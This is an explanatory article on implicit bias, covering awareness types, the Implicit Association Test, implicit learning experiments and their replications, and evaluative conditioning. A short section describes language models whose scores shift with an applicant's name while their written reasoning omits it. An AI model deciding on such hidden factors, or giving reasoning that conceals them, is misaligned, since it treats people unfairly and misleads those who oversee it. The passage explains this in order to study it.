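# Passively Learned Bias: How Implicit Biases Form Without Awareness and Why Their Holders May Not Detect Them

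## What does it mean to hold a bias without knowing it?

Implicit bias occurs when a feature of a person or thing affects someone's judgement without their being aware of the effect. The idea comes from social psychology, where researchers in the 1980s and 1990s borrowed methods from the study of memory to look for attitudes and stereotypes that people did not report when asked. The term has since spread to law, medicine, staff training and everyday speech. Psychologists disagree about how people acquire such biases, often without trying to learn anything, and how much of them they can notice afterwards. They also disagree about what "implicit" means.

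Suppose a recruiter reads two applications for the same job, one from Heather and one from Latonya. Both applicants have the same qualifications and six years of relevant work. The recruiter gives Heather eight out of ten and Latonya six, and tells a colleague that Heather has the stronger experience. The recruiter sincerely believes this, but nothing in the applications supports it, and swapping the names would have swapped the scores.

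A bias is a systematic effect of a feature on a judgement. One pair of scores cannot establish a bias, since the recruiter may have been tired when reading the second application. An experimenter would have to swap the names across many applications and see whether the scores changed with them. An irrelevant feature is one that should not matter to the judgement by the judge's own standards. The name is irrelevant here because the recruiter would agree that a first name does not indicate how well someone will do the job.

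*Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) limits the definition to cues of social category, such as race and gender. Some commentators objected that an effect should be called "bias" only when it is unfair or harms somebody. *Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures*, the same researchers' reply, separated the question of whether an effect is a bias from whether it is unfair or harmful. Most people would want someone giving directions to consider whether the listener is walking or using a wheelchair, but few would want the same fact to influence the size of the listener's pay rise. The cue has an effect in both cases, and whether the effect is wrong depends on context and values.

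The recruiter could have learned to prefer one name without being taught to. Years of seeing who held senior posts, or hearing how colleagues talked about certain neighbourhoods, could have led the recruiter to associate some names with competence. Passive learning means acquiring an association from experience without intending to learn it. The learner may still have noticed the pattern, since people notice many things they never set out to learn.

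### Awareness of what?

Calling the recruiter "unaware" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) lists several things a person might not know about a bias, and three of them matter most in the psychological research.

*Source awareness* is knowing where an attitude came from. A recruiter lacks it if they feel slightly more at ease with one name than with the other and cannot say why. *Content awareness* is knowing that one has the attitude. A recruiter with this awareness could admit, if pressed, to warming to names like Heather. *Impact awareness* is knowing that the attitude, or the name itself, is affecting the judgement one is making.

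A person can have one of these kinds of awareness without the others. The recruiter might know about the warmth towards Heather and still believe that the score reflected experience alone, which is content awareness without impact awareness. Implicit bias in the sense defined above is a lack of impact awareness, whether or not the person knows about the underlying attitude or its origin. The encyclopedia entry reports one influential view that people typically know the content of the attitudes that indirect tests pick up but lack the other two kinds of awareness. Evidence that someone lacks one kind is therefore weak evidence about the rest, and much of the dispute over "unconscious bias" comes from switching between the kinds without noticing.

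### The 1995 definition

The modern use of "implicit" comes from research on memory. People who have casually read a list of words are later more likely to complete word fragments with those words, even if they remember the list poorly. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) applied the idea that past experience can affect performance without being recalled to social life. They defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that shape how favourably a person feels, thinks or acts towards people, places, policies and other social objects.

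On its face, the definition describes a lack of source awareness, in which the person cannot identify the experience that influenced them, or identifies the wrong one. A footnote widens it to include people who can identify the experience but lack impact awareness. For example, a student may know about having received a high grade in a course, and presumably about liking the course too, but not suspect that the grade influences his or her answers in the end-of-term evaluation. The definition does not require people to be unaware of the attitude itself, although later readers often assumed it did.

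Greenwald and Banaji also proposed testing for such effects by drawing attention to the cue and seeing whether its influence shrinks. They cited a telephone survey in which Schwarz and Clore found that people rated their lives more highly on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. This suggests that people had not knowingly taken the weather into account, though the question could also have changed what they were thinking about. Greenwald and Banaji expected similar effects in hiring, university admissions and staff appraisal, and thought that people would often reject the resulting judgements if they learned of the influence.

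In 1995, the field lacked a good way to measure such attitudes in individuals. Greenwald and Banaji went through a year's issues of four journals and found 47 studies that measured attitudes. All 47 used self-report, and only six also used an indirect measure.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

Three years later, Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that infers associations from differences in response speed. They explained the principle with a thought experiment. Suppose you must say "hello" to every male face and male name, and "goodbye" to every female face and female name. This is easy. Now suppose you must say "hello" to male faces and *female* names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Sorting only the faces or only the names is still easy,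 but sorting both together is hard, because you already associate male faces with male names and the rule requires a different response to each. You have to slow down to avoid mistakes, and how much you slow down indicates how strong the association is.

The race version of the test applies this to names and to words with a pleasant or unpleasant meaning. The participant sits at a keyboard and sorts each item with a left-hand or right-hand key, as fast as possible. In one of the orders that Greenwald and colleagues used, the five steps run as follows:

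1. The participant sorts first names, with names recognisable in the United States as Black (Latonya, Ebony) on the left and names recognisable as White (Heather, Katie) on the right.
2. The participant sorts words, with pleasant ones (lucky, honor) on the left and unpleasant ones (poison, grief) on the right.
3. The two tasks alternate. Black names and pleasant words share the left key, and White names and unpleasant words share the right.
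4. The participant practises the names alone with the sides reversed.
5. The tasks alternate again. White names and pleasant words now share the left key, and Black names and unpleasant words share the right.

The score compares the response times of step 3 with those of step 5. In the original scoring, Greenwald and colleagues dropped the first two trials of each block, counted any response faster than 300 milliseconds as 300 and any slower than 3,000 as 3,000, and took logarithms to stop a few slow responses from dominating. The measure is then a difference of averages:

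IAT effect = mean log response time in step 3 − mean log response time in step 5

A positive result means the person sorted faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words, and zero means the pairing made no difference to their speed.

The score is relative, so it cannot show whether a person finds it easy to put White names with good words or hard to put Black names with them. It also depends on more than the person's associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a statistical model that splits performance into four parts: the association that comes to mind, the ability to work out the correct key, the ability to override the association, and general response habits such as favouring the right hand. Older people tend to score higher on the race test than younger people, which might reflect stronger associations or just weaker control over them.

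The test became well known largely through Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take IATs and receive feedback. *Implicit social cognition*, an overview by Kurdi and Banaji, who are sympathetic to the method, reports on about 1.3 million White American visitors who took the race test between 2004 and 2016. When asked directly, 39 per cent said they preferred their own group, while 73 per cent showed such a preference on the IAT. Among about 219,000 Black American visitors the gap was reversed, with 53 per cent reporting a preference for their own group and 42 per cent showing one on the test. These people chose to visit the site, so the figures do not describe the whole population. The gap among White visitors encouraged the belief that the test had uncovered attitudes people did not know they held, but such a gap would also appear if many people knew their attitudes and preferred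 not to state them.

### The dispute over the word "implicit"

Researchers and journalists commonly describe the IAT as a test of implicit bias. Gawronski and colleagues argue that this conflates what the IAT measures with implicit bias. To show implicit bias in their sense, a researcher has to establish that a social category cue affected someone's response and that the person was unaware of the effect. Implicit bias is then a pattern in behaviour that needs explaining, so it cannot also be the explanation. If we say that the recruiter favoured Heather because of an implicit bias, and our only evidence for the bias is that the recruiter favoured her, the explanation is circular.

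Bias on an implicit measure, such as an IAT score, meets the requirement of an effect but usually not the requirement of unawareness. Most people notice during the test that they are slower and make more mistakes in one of the combined tasks. They may be unable to prevent this, but a response can be unintended and hard to control without being unconscious, as when a person feels a blush coming on. A researcher who wants to call the bias in an IAT score unconscious therefore needs separate evidence that the person is unaware of it.

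IAT scores correlate only weakly with self-reports, and Gawronski and colleagues consider whether this is because people know nothing of their biases until they take the test. Weak correlations also have other causes. Response-time measures contain a lot of random error, and some people keep their views to themselves. The correlation tends to be large among people who make little effort to control prejudiced reactions and close to zero among those who make a great deal of effort. People can also predict their own IAT scores fairly well, although one commentator, Krajbich, objected that asking them for a prediction may itself make them aware of their biases.

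The other possibility is that the score, even if people are aware of it, identifies those who behave in biased ways elsewhere without knowing it. A 2019 meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues counts against this. Across 217 research reports, IAT-type scores had a small relation to behaviour towards other groups, and the relation was no stronger for behaviour involving little awareness. The evidence is limited, however, because few of the original studies checked what participants knew. For example, experimenters have measured how far people choose to sit from a Black person, but have seldom checked whether those people realised that race had anything to do with it.

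That IAT takers notice their own slow key presses doesn't show that a recruiter would notice a name changing a candidate's score out of ten. Gawronski and colleagues want researchers to study such cases directly by varying the cue and then checking whether people are aware of its effect. A false self-report would not prove that the recruiter was unaware, since the recruiter might know and be too embarrassed to say. They suggest studying people who strongly want to be fair and are able to correct themselves. If the name still sways those people, the most likely reason is that they do not realise it.

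By the authors' count, nine of the eleven commentaries on the article agreed that implicit bias and bias on implicit measures are different things if "implicit" means unconscious. But Greenwald and Banaji, in *The Implicit Revolution* (2017), had already endorsed a different usage, in which "implicit" means only "indirectly measured", because the form of a question does not reveal the process behind the answer. An American student asked directly who the first president was will think of "George Washington" without effort, much as a word from a half-forgotten list may come to mind in a word-fragment task. Greenwald and Banaji admitted that they sometimes lapse into using "implicit" as if it meant unconscious.

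This usage is safe, but an IAT score then carries no information about awareness. Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, complained that researchers keep going back to using "implicit" to mean "unconscious". They pointed to a review by Greenwald and Lai that opens with attitudes "of which the actor may lack awareness" and closes with a warning against reading "implicit" as "unconscious". They also found researchers using the word to mean "automatic" or "associative" (based on simple mental links between ideas), and they recommended that attitude researchers stop using it.

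Corneille and Béna (2022), in *The “implicit bias” wording is a relic*, propose replacing "implicit bias" with "unconscious social categorization effect", which usefully names the condition that someone would have to prove. Gawronski and colleagues declined to use the phrase because, they argue, categorisation is a mental process, whereas some cues, such as facial features, can influence people regardless of how they categorise the face. Corneille and Béna also worry that a loose claim of unawareness may work as an excuse. They cite work by Daumeyer and colleagues in which people who read that the bias was implicit held discriminators less accountable.

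The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack gives the most sceptical reply, arguing in Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* that thirty years of research have produced no credible evidence of people acting on prejudice without awareness. Many of the experiments that seemed to show this used subliminal priming, which flashes a word or picture too briefly for people to report it, and subliminal priming studies have replicated poorly. Schimmack would define implicit bias as the effect of automatically activated stereotypes and attitudes, because that is what researchers have studied. Schimmack's view of the evidence is closer to the others' than the tone suggests. Gawronski and colleagues concede that studies with proper awareness checks are scarce, and Corneille and Béna call unconscious influence plausible but unproven. A shortage of good tests is a reason to withhold judgement about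 unconscious prejudice, but Schimmack goes further and calls looking for it a waste of resources.

Project Implicit's staff have moved somewhat away from the older claims. Ratliff and Smith, two insiders, report in a history of the project quoted by Replication Index that it now uses the term "active awareness", because people may be unaware of a bias only because they haven't thought hard about it, rather than because they can't detect it. A recruiter who has never considered the effect of names might therefore detect the bias on reflection, but one who has already looked carefully and found nothing is less likely to.

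### Language models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could be given the same two applications. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers after each batch to make the correct continuation more probable. In doing so, the model picks up patterns in the text, including many that no developer chose to teach. In post-training, developers adjust it further using example answers and feedback on its own answers from people or automatic checks. Many models also generate a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer and can leave out something that affected it. If swapping Heather for Latonya changes the model's scores but its written reasoning rarely mentions the name, researchers call this an unverbalized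 bias. The term describes a mismatch between the model's decisions and its written reasoning, and it can apply whether or not the model is aware of anything.

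## Can people learn a pattern they never notice?

People learn a great deal without trying. Children, for example, follow the grammar of their first language years before they can state its rules. Psychologists call this implicit learning: a person picks up a pattern unintentionally and cannot say afterwards what it was. Experiments have often shown that people learn unintentionally, but the evidence that they know nothing about the pattern is much weaker and depends heavily on how the experimenter asked about it.

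Most experiments test whether people can state or recognise the regularity, for instance that the kind women in a set of photographs had long hair. These tests come closest to measuring source awareness, since any new expectation came from the regularity. Someone could pass such a test and still lack impact awareness, not realising that a stranger's hair is now affecting their answers.

### Reber's letter strings

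In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that looked arbitrary but came from a finite-state grammar. Such a grammar works like a map of rooms joined by one-way doors. Each door carries a letter, and any walk from the entrance to the exit spells a permitted string. A very small one might have these rules:

- At the entrance, write T and go to room 1, or write V and go to room 2.
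- In room 1, write P and stay, write X and go to room 2, or write S and leave.
- In room 2, write X and stay, or write V and leave.

TPPS and TPXXV obey the rules. VXPS breaks them, because room 2 has no door marked P.

The standard experiment has four steps:

1. The participant studies a set of grammatical strings as a memory exercise, and the experimenter does not mention any rules.
2. The experimenter reveals that the strings followed rules, without saying what the rules were.
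3. The participant sorts new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones and gets no feedback. Half of the strings are grammatical.
4. The experimenter asks what the rules were.

People usually sort the new strings well above chance but cannot put the rules into words (Karpicke and Pisoni, 2004). Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar's abstract rules without knowing it.

They may have learned something much simpler. A participant who remembers only that PS and XV came up often and that XP never did could reject VXPS and still truthfully tell the experimenter that they knew no rules. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested this idea with strings made of permitted pairs in forbidden places. In the small grammar above, PPXV is such a string, because every pair in it is legal but no string may begin with P. People were very poor at judging these strings,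 though still better than chance. In another experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau used a recognition test to measure which pairs people consciously knew, and this knowledge appeared to be enough to explain their scores on the standard task. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, similarly found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole ones.

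The size of the learning effect is also less certain than it looks, because people who have learned nothing do not always score 50 per cent. Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003), in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, compiled results from 16 experiments that included untrained participants, whose accuracy ranged from 45 to 60 per cent. Some test strings evidently look more regular than others even to untrained people.

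People also sort strings deliberately, which makes sorting an odd way to measure unconscious knowledge. Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, measured speed instead. In their first experiment, 28 adults heard three nonsense words, such as "bek kiv jat", and clicked each one on a screen as quickly as they could. The first word always determined the third, so anyone who had learned the link should have clicked the third word sooner. They found little sign of this in three experiments with words, object names and shapes, although two earlier studies with similar tasks had reported it.

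### Hair length and kindness

In experiments published in 1986, the psychologist Pawel Lewicki used faces and personalities instead of letter strings, which have no social meaning. He tested whether people would pick up a covariation, a tendency of two features to go together, between someone's appearance and character. Participants looked at photographs of women while listening to descriptions of their personalities. The descriptions implied that women with one hair length were kind and women with the other were capable, and nobody drew attention to hair. Participants then saw new faces with the question "Kind?" or "Capable?", and Lewicki timed their answers.

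Participants answered more slowly when the new woman's hair matched the trait in the question. Lewicki proposed that people can quickly dismiss a question they know nothing about, but take longer when their memory contains something relevant to search. When asked what they had based their answers on, participants did not mention the link with hair. That question concerns impact awareness, so someone who had noticed the link might still have answered "her smile".

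Slower answers show that hair length made a difference, but not that participants thought the long-haired women were kinder. A 1990 experiment by Hill, Lewicki and colleagues measured judgements directly. In training, fair professors always had long faces and unfair ones short faces. Afterwards, participants tended to rate new long faces as fairer, but could not state the pattern in an exit survey.

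In *Nonconscious Acquisition of Information*, Lewicki, Hill and Czyzewska (1992) drew the strong conclusion from this line of work that unconscious learning is faster than conscious thought and can handle patterns too complex for it. In one of their studies, members of a psychology department who knew the research was about unconscious cognition searched for a target that moved around a computer screen in a pattern. They got worse when the pattern changed. They noticed this, but none of them worked out why, and some suspected that the experimenters were flashing subliminal images to distract them. In another study, students who had shown signs of learning a pattern were offered $100 to find it. None of them did, though some spent many hours looking.

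Lewicki and colleagues also reported that participants who had come to treat a facial feature as a sign of some trait still said they were convinced the two were unrelated. If so, they lacked content awareness as well as source awareness.

### A bias that strengthens itself

In 1989 Hill, Lewicki and colleagues argued that a learned bias can grow without new evidence. Participants first saw material containing a hidden covariation, during supposed training in "intuitive interpretation". In one line of this work, the material was videotapes of other students, some of whom expressed sadness or depression. Participants then judged a very long series of new, ambiguous cases by intuition. Nothing in these cases supported the covariation, yet participants' answers gradually came to agree with it more.

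The proposed mechanism is a loop. When a person meets somebody who has the feature and behaves ambiguously, the existing bias leads them to see the expected trait. They then remember the encounter as another case of the feature and the trait occurring together, which strengthens the bias. For example, a recruiter who had met two poor candidates with the same accent might mistake an ordinary pause by a third candidate with that accent for hesitation, and then meet a fourth with three bad examples in mind. Lewicki and colleagues thought that very little evidence, in some circumstances a single case, could start the process.

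This would explain how people come to hold biases that nothing in their surroundings supports. But the 1992 review doesn't give sample sizes or effect sizes for the experiments, and the drift may have a more ordinary cause. People who answer many questions in a row without feedback may settle on a hunch and knowingly apply it more and more consistently. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to check what participants believed during the series as well as at the end.

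Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues explain the persistence of false stereotypes about faces differently. They propose that people learn regularities quickly from very few examples and then stop looking for more, so they never collect the evidence that would correct a mistaken impression. In Lewicki's loop, the person keeps collecting evidence but misreads it. Telling the recruiter to interview more candidates with the accent should help if the recruiter has seen too few, but could make the bias worse if the recruiter misreads each interview.

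### The replications

In 1997, Hilde Hendrickx, Jan De Houwer and colleagues tried to reproduce Lewicki's findings with three direct replications and nine conceptual ones, which tested the same idea with different materials. Tran and Pashler (2017), in *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition*, report that only one of the twelve confirmed the original finding. When Hendrickx and colleagues repeated the professor experiment, they replaced the open exit question with a recognition questionnaire that also asked people to elaborate. Participants who could describe the link between face length and fairness rated long faces as fairer, and those who could not showed no such effect.

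Tran and Pashler conclude that nobody should assume Lewicki's results are valid. In *Implicit Covariation Learning*, Hendrickx and De Houwer (1997) drew a milder conclusion from their own findings. They doubted that the effect was general or robust, suggested it might appear only under certain conditions, and thought other tasks produced implicit learning of covariations more easily.

Lewicki, Hill and Czyzewska replied in the same year that the replications had put people in the wrong frame of mind. They argued that the effect appears when people process a face or scene "globally", taking it in as a whole, which realistic, meaningful material leads them to do, and not when they inspect the parts analytically. A 2001 study by Stamov-Roßnagel provides some independent support. People learned a covariation in pictures of brain scans when told to view each scan as a whole, but not when told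 to examine it quarter by quarter. The effect also appeared only when the pictures were shown too briefly for people to work out the pattern. But several of Lewicki's own successful experiments used grids of characters and other material that was far from realistic. It is also unclear how a difference in frame of mind would explain the failure of direct replications, which were meant to follow the original procedure.

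Barker and Andrade (2007), in *Hidden co-variation detection produces faster, not slower, social judgements*, repeated Lewicki's hair-length task with 32 students and found an effect in the opposite direction. To control the pictures better, they edited each photograph so that the same woman appeared with long hair for some students and short hair for others. Students saw six faces for 15 seconds each, three with descriptions implying kindness and three with descriptions implying capability, and then answered eight questions about four new faces. Students took an average of 2.70 seconds to answer when hair and trait matched the earlier pattern and 2.92 seconds when they did not. They also said "yes" to 106 of the 128 matching questions and 86 of the 128 others.

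The second result is more relevant to bias because it shows that hair length shifted the judgement itself. All 32 students said they had used some aspect of the woman's appearance, typically naming her eyes or smile. But this was the only question about awareness, so we can't tell whether they had noticed the pattern during training. The difference in speed only just reached statistical significance. And if both faster and slower answers can count as signs of learning, a chance difference in either direction can be mistaken for learning. Barker and Andrade report a suggestion by Hendrickx and colleagues that Lewicki's slower responses came from poor balancing of the test items.

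Tran and Pashler looked for unnoticed learning in a setting where it would pay. In their computer game, a cartoon demon passed behind a screen and came out on the left or the right, and players scored by clicking on it before it escaped. Long horns always meant left and short horns always meant right. Of the 97 players, 26 played with this rule in force and received no hint of it. Thirteen of them could describe the rule afterwards, and all thirteen had achieved a perfect block of 30 plays. Eleven could not describe it, and they did no better than a control group for whom the demon moved at random. (The answers of the other two were too muddled to classify.)

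Eleven people are too few to rule out a small effect, and a vague feeling about horns might not have helped in a game that rewarded deliberate planning. People can also report learning rules that never existed. In the control group, which had no pattern to discover, 17 of the 21 members offered a theory of where the demon would go, with an average confidence of 59 per cent.

### What it takes to show that someone is unaware

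In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John set out two conditions that a test of awareness must meet before failing it counts as evidence that a person is unaware. One is relevance, meaning that the test must cover the information that changed the person's behaviour. Asking for the rules of Reber's grammar fails this condition if people were relying on letter pairs. The $100 search may fail it too. Lewicki himself described the pattern as too complex for conscious reasoning, but a student who noticed a simpler tendency in the target's movements could have used it to respond faster, and would have had no reason to offer it as the answer.

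The other condition is sensitivity, which means the test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, including knowledge that is vague or that the person doubts. Open questions often miss such knowledge because people tend to leave out what they are unsure of. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* examined how people overlook an unexpected object while concentrating on something else. Participants were generally cautious about saying "yes" when asked if they had noticed anything unusual, and those who said "no" could still score above chance when made to choose the object's location or colour.

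Forced-choice tests are more sensitive, but they can count unconscious knowledge as awareness, because unconscious learning might guide a person's guess to the right answer. Defenders of implicit learning therefore have as much reason to object to a strict test as sceptics have to object to a lenient one.

Many researchers try to get around the problem by giving everyone an awareness test, then setting aside those who do well and checking whether the rest still show the effect. Shanks, Malejka and Vadillo (2021) explain in *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* why it is a mistake to call any remaining effect unconscious. Every awareness test contains some random error, so the people with the lowest scores include some who were aware of the pattern but unlucky on the test.

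Take an invented study of 100 people in which the effect is how many points kinder they rate a stranger with long hair. Fifty noticed the pattern in training and show an effect of 30 points. The other fifty noticed nothing, learned nothing and show no effect. The awareness test then wrongly labels 10 of the aware learners as unaware, perhaps because they were tired or misread a question. The "unaware" group now has 60 members, and its average is:

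(10 × 30 + 50 × 0) / 60 = 5 points

The group that failed the awareness test still favours long hair by 5 points. This looks like unconscious learning, yet no unaware person in the study learned anything. Recruiting more people would make the misleading result look far more certain. With 500 aware learners, 500 unaware people and the same rate of mislabelling, the average would still be 5 points. Knowing how often the test mislabels people would help. A researcher who knew that it missed one aware learner in five could work out that mislabelling alone would produce those 5 points.

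The same 5 points could also come from sixty truly unaware people who had each learned a little. Shanks and colleagues argue that one performance score and one awareness score per person are generally not enough to distinguish these explanations. They also point out that when researchers pool many small studies of supposedly unconscious learning, awareness often turns out to be above chance. *Unconscious or underpowered?*, a paper on one such visual search task, argues that small samples and unreliable awareness measures make it easy to miss knowledge that people have.

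### Learning which faces go together

*Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* (Hong and Kim, 2026) shows how much these difficulties still matter. Contextual cueing is the tendency to find something faster when its surroundings have become familiar. In earlier studies, those surroundings were usually arrangements of letters or shapes. Hong and Kim had students search for the one woman's face in a crowd of men's faces, and shuffled the positions every time so that only social information could help. For half of the women, the crowd always contained the same clue, and for the other half the clue kept changing. Hong and Kim measured search time, so their experiments concern the learning of social patterns and do not show whether such learning biases opinions of people.

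| Constant clue | Students | Late search time, constant clue | Late search time, changing clue | Said they noticed | Average on forced choice (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which men appeared with her | 20 | 1.38 s | 1.45 s | 0 | 11.9% (12.5%) |
| The mix of angry and happy faces | 16 | 1.33 s | 1.87 s | 9 | 4.5% (7.1%) |
| Who was facing whom | 20 | 1.19 s | 1.33 s | 9 | 8.6% (7.1%) |

Students found the women with constant clues faster in the second half of all three experiments. The evidence is weakest for the first clue, because an analysis across all eight stages of that experiment did not support an effect. The effect appeared only when Hong and Kim compared the first half with the second, which they had not planned to do.

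The two awareness measures differed most on the mix of emotions. Nine of the 16 students said they had noticed that particular women went with particular moods, but as a group they could not match the women to the moods. The results can differ because a student could notice that the mood of the crowd was informative without remembering that one woman always came with eleven angry faces and four happy ones. Hong and Kim suggest that the yes-or-no question may pick up vague impressions formed after the event, while the matching task may miss partial knowledge.

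Hong and Kim then removed everyone who had scored above chance on the matching task. The effect remained in all three experiments, though it shrank in the third. Shanks and colleagues criticise this procedure, and the mood experiment shows how little it can do to separate aware participants from unaware ones. Only seven matching questions counted in that experiment, each with fourteen possible answers, and the five students who were excluded had averaged one correct answer. Someone guessing would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one right. At least four of the nine students who said they had noticed the pattern stayed in the supposedly unaware group.

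Hong and Kim make a better argument from a further analysis, in which neither awareness measure predicted how much a student benefited from the clues. If conscious knowledge caused the benefit, students with more of it should have benefited more. But scores that depend on one or two lucky answers would hardly correlate with anything, and Hong and Kim accept that awareness may have contributed to the effect in the third experiment.

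## Can repeated pairing create likes and dislikes without awareness?

People often come to like or dislike something because of what it appears with. If a stranger's face keeps appearing beside pictures of puppies, people tend to rate that stranger a little more warmly than one whose face appeared beside unpleasant pictures. Psychologists call this change in liking evaluative conditioning. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, note that a group can take on the bad reputation of another group it often appears with, and that people may come to dislike a messenger who brings bad news. A recruiter who has heard one accent mostly from criminals in television dramas could come to dislike the accent in the same way.

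The largest and most careful experiments on evaluative conditioning give little support to the idea that people learn likes and dislikes from pairings they don't notice, although a few results suggest that they do. Researchers have debated the question for decades. Evaluative conditioning seems a good place to look for learning without awareness, because learning that two things go together is much simpler than learning a grammar. Researchers usually test whether people noticed the pairing or remember it, which is close to testing source awareness. They seldom ask whether people realise that the new liking is affecting a choice.

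### Two theories and what they predict

According to dual-process theory, people acquire likes and dislikes in two ways. They reason consciously about how things are related, and they also form simple links in memory between things that occur close together, whether or not they notice the pairing. According to propositional theory, people learn from pairings only by forming a belief about them, such as "this accent goes with criminals", which requires noticing that the two occur together.

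The theories also disagree about whether the meaning of a pairing matters. Corneille and Mertens (2020), in *Behavioral and Physiological Evidence Challenges the Automatic Acquisition of Evaluations*, use the example of a painkiller, which people take when they are in pain. A simple link between the painkiller and pain should make people dislike it somewhat, even if they know it brings relief. If only beliefs count, they should like it. Corneille and Mertens describe the evidence for such simple links as preliminary.

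Two other accounts make more specific predictions. Under implicit misattribution, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio favour, the puppy causes a pleasant feeling that the person mistakes for a feeling about the face. The mistake is easiest to make when the person does not know where the feeling came from. Under memory-based accounts, people judge the face by consciously recalling whether it was paired with something good or bad.

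| Account | If the person never noticed the pairing | If the person noticed it and later forgot it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-process | Liking can change | Liking can change |
| Implicit misattribution | Liking changes, perhaps more than usual | Liking changes less, because noticing makes the mistake harder |
| Propositional | No change | Liking can change, if the person formed an opinion while still aware of the pairing |
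| Memory-based | No change | No change, unless the person still recalls that it came with something good or bad |

A reliable effect among people who never noticed the pairing would therefore refute the propositional theory. Failing to find one would not refute dual-process theory, because that theory allows unaware learning but does not predict it in every experiment. Repeated failures under conditions that should favour the effect would, however, weaken the case for a separate, unaware kind of learning. An effect among people who did notice the pairing cannot distinguish between the two theories, since both predict it.

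### The surveillance task

Olson and Fazio published the best-known evidence for unaware conditioning in 2001. They disguised the pairings as distractions in a task about something else. Twenty years later, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in twelve laboratories. Olson and Fazio helped to adapt the procedure and approved it, and Olson's own laboratory took part. Each session ran as follows:

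1. The participant plays a security guard, watching a screen for a particular cartoon creature and pressing the space bar whenever it appears. The target changes in each of five rounds.
2. Each round has 86 displays, including blank ones, which last 1.5 seconds each and follow one another without a pause. Eight of them show one of two other creatures next to a word or picture. One creature always comes with something pleasant, such as the word "terrific", and the other with something unpleasant, such as "harmful". By the end, each creature has appeared in 20 of these pairings.
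3. The participant fills in two personality questionnaires, which create a delay.
4. The participant chooses quickly between pairs of pictures. Ten of the 30 choices involve one or both of the creatures, which gives a preference score from −10 to +10.
5. The experimenter asks what the participant noticed.

The task makes people look at the pairings but gives them no reason to think about them. To find out who had noticed the pairings, Olson and Fazio asked two open questions: whether anything was unusual about how the words and pictures appeared, and whether there was anything systematic about which ones appeared together. They counted a participant as aware only if he or she correctly described both pairings, so someone who wrote that one creature always came with nice words but didn't mention the other counted as unaware.

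Moran and colleagues suspected this criterion was too generous, so they planned three others in advance. The table shows the average preference, in standard deviations, for the creature paired with pleasant things after they removed everyone who counted as aware.

| Who counted as aware | People left | Average preference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Those who correctly described both pairings (the 2001 criterion) | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
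| Those who mentioned any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| Those who said "yes" when told about such pairings and asked if they had seen them | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
| Those who said "yes" and also picked the right creatures | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |

The original effect appeared again under the original criterion, but it was small, at 0.12. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 55 people in 100 leaned towards the creature with the pleasant pairings, compared with 50 if the pairings had no effect. Under the other three criteria, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

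Earlier experiments had looked more convincing than the replication. Moran and colleagues found 23 published experiments that used the task, with an average effect of 0.20. Journals tend to publish positive results, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the experiments were also far too small. If the true effect is the size found in the replication, a typical experiment had about a 14 per cent chance of a significant result, yet 48 per cent reported one.

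In a reply printed with the paper, Olson and Fazio read the new results very differently, calling them an "unqualified replication". They pointed out that the effect went in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories, and that the results did not differ significantly across the four criteria. They also argued that a strict criterion can exclude unaware people, because their new liking for a creature may lead them to guess correctly that it came with pleasant things.

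### The partly aware participants

Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), several of whom had contributed to the replication, reanalyzed its data in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*. They divided the participants into three groups by their answers to the open questions. The 110 fully aware people, who described both pairings correctly, had an average preference of 0.31. Another 333 were partly aware. They reported one pairing, mixed up the two creatures, or mentioned pairings without saying which were pleasant, and their average was 0.36. The remaining 1,007 reported no pairing, and their average was 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

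The 2001 criterion had put the partly aware people in the unaware group. A rough average of the two shows what this does:

(333 × 0.36 + 1,007 × 0.05) / 1,340 ≈ 0.13

This is very close to the 0.12 that Moran and colleagues reported. Partly aware participants made up a quarter of the supposedly unaware group and accounted for about 70 per cent of its effect. The groups defined by the first two criteria mostly contained the same people, which also explains why their results did not differ significantly.

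In their strictest test, Kurdi and colleagues excluded anyone who counted as aware on any of the four criteria. The remaining 665 people had an average preference of 0.00, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10. Olson and Fazio's objection about guessing has some force here, because for two of the criteria the researchers described the pairings to participants before asking about them. It has less force against the division into three groups, because the open questions gave participants no pairing to guess at.

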